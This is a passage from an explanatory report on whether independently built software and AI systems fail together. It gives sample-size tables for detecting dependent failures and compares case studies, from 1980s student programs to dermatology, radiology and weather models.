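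One failure isn't enough to show dependence. The next table gives the number of inputs needed for a roughly 80% chance of rejecting independence at the usual 5% level, assuming the individual failure rates are known and all inputs in the class are equally hard.

| Each system fails | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, actual | Inputs from the class | Ordinary uses to collect them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
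| 10% | 1% | 3% | 260 | 260,000 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.03% | 26,000 | 26 million |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% | 510 | 510,000 |

In the first row, 260 inputs would produce 2.6 joint failures by chance and 7.8 at the real rate, so six or more would count as evidence of dependence. In the second row, both systems are ten times as reliable and the ratio to the baseline is still 3, so the test needs a hundred times as many inputs. In the third row, the second system still fails 30% of the time when the first does, and a single joint failure in 510 inputs is enough to reject independence.

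Testing the excess claim takes more data than this, because the test compares the excess in the tail with the excess elsewhere, and both figures are uncertain. Related inputs, such as heat records from one heatwave, also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones.

Existing tests are small by this standard. All of Chen's models failed on 17 of the 330 mathematics questions, which is consistent with a true rate of shared failure from 3.0% to 8.1%. At least one model correctly answered each of the 130 multiple-choice science questions, but the true rate there could still be as high as 2.3%.

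Testing only unusual inputs, as Knight and Leveson did, gives the researcher enough of them to study. But the researcher then has to know how common each kind of input is in normal use to convert the results into real failure rates.

### The cases side by side

The table applies both claims to the main cases.

| Case | How the tail was defined | Joint failure measured? | Difficulty separated out? | What the data support |
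|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 student programs, 1986 | No separate tail: every input was an unusual event | Yes | No | Strong dependence, and neither claim tested |
| 20 NASA programs | By the state of the sensors | Yes | Partly | The difficulty claim. A larger share of failures coincided in easier conditions, which counts against the excess claim |
| 34 Hong Kong programs | By the state of the sensors, with a category for exceptional cases | Yes | Partly | Difficulty explains one pair's overlap. Another pair had an excess in the exceptional cases |
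| Contest programs by thousands of people | By the share of programs failing on each input | Yes | From the same failures | Little variation in difficulty on one simple problem, so little concentration |
| 48 programs by AI agents, 2026 | Not defined | Yes | No | Overlap from one mistake, and neither claim tested |
| AI programs for 224 contest problems | Edge cases, such as the largest permitted input | Yes | No | Slightly more overlap on edge cases, for unknown reasons |
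| Commercial services (Toups and colleagues) | By human disagreement, on one set of photographs | Yes | Partly | The difficulty claim. The excess claim depends on the measure |
| Two dermatology models | Images that both dermatologists got wrong | Yes | Partly | Overlap beyond chance only on those images, which fits both claims |
| Brain-bleed detectors | Bleeds that the first radiologist missed | Yes, for each product with the radiologist | No | The difficulty claim |
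| Models trained on the same people or on different people | Not defined | Yes | Yes, by using the same test for both | An excess from shared data, but not whether it is larger in the tail |
| Language-model leaderboards (Jo and colleagues) | By the models' own results | Yes | Yes, but with circular estimates | Mostly the difficulty claim, with some excess among related models |
| ImageNet classifiers (Guo) | Images that every classifier got wrong | Yes | Labels checked, difficulty not | Mostly false shared failure, with a small real remainder |
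| Copies of a weather model trained without strong cyclones | By absence from the training data | Yes | Yes, by comparison with fully trained copies | The excess claim, for copies of one design |
| AI weather models on record-breaking events | By past records | No, only limits on it | No | Neither claim tested |

The cyclone experiment comes closest to establishing the excess claim, because the gap in the training data made the copies fail together on strong storms but not on everyday weather. But it tested only copies of one design, not systems from separate developers.

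The dermatology result, which comes from separately built models, supports the same conclusion. But it rests on 155 images, and some were probably harder than others. That variation in difficulty alone would produce overlap above the baseline within the group, as it did in the mixture of easy and hard inputs above.

Weather records offer the best chance of a better test soon. Several organisations have built models separately, and Zhang and colleagues could count the models' shared misses without running any new forecasts.
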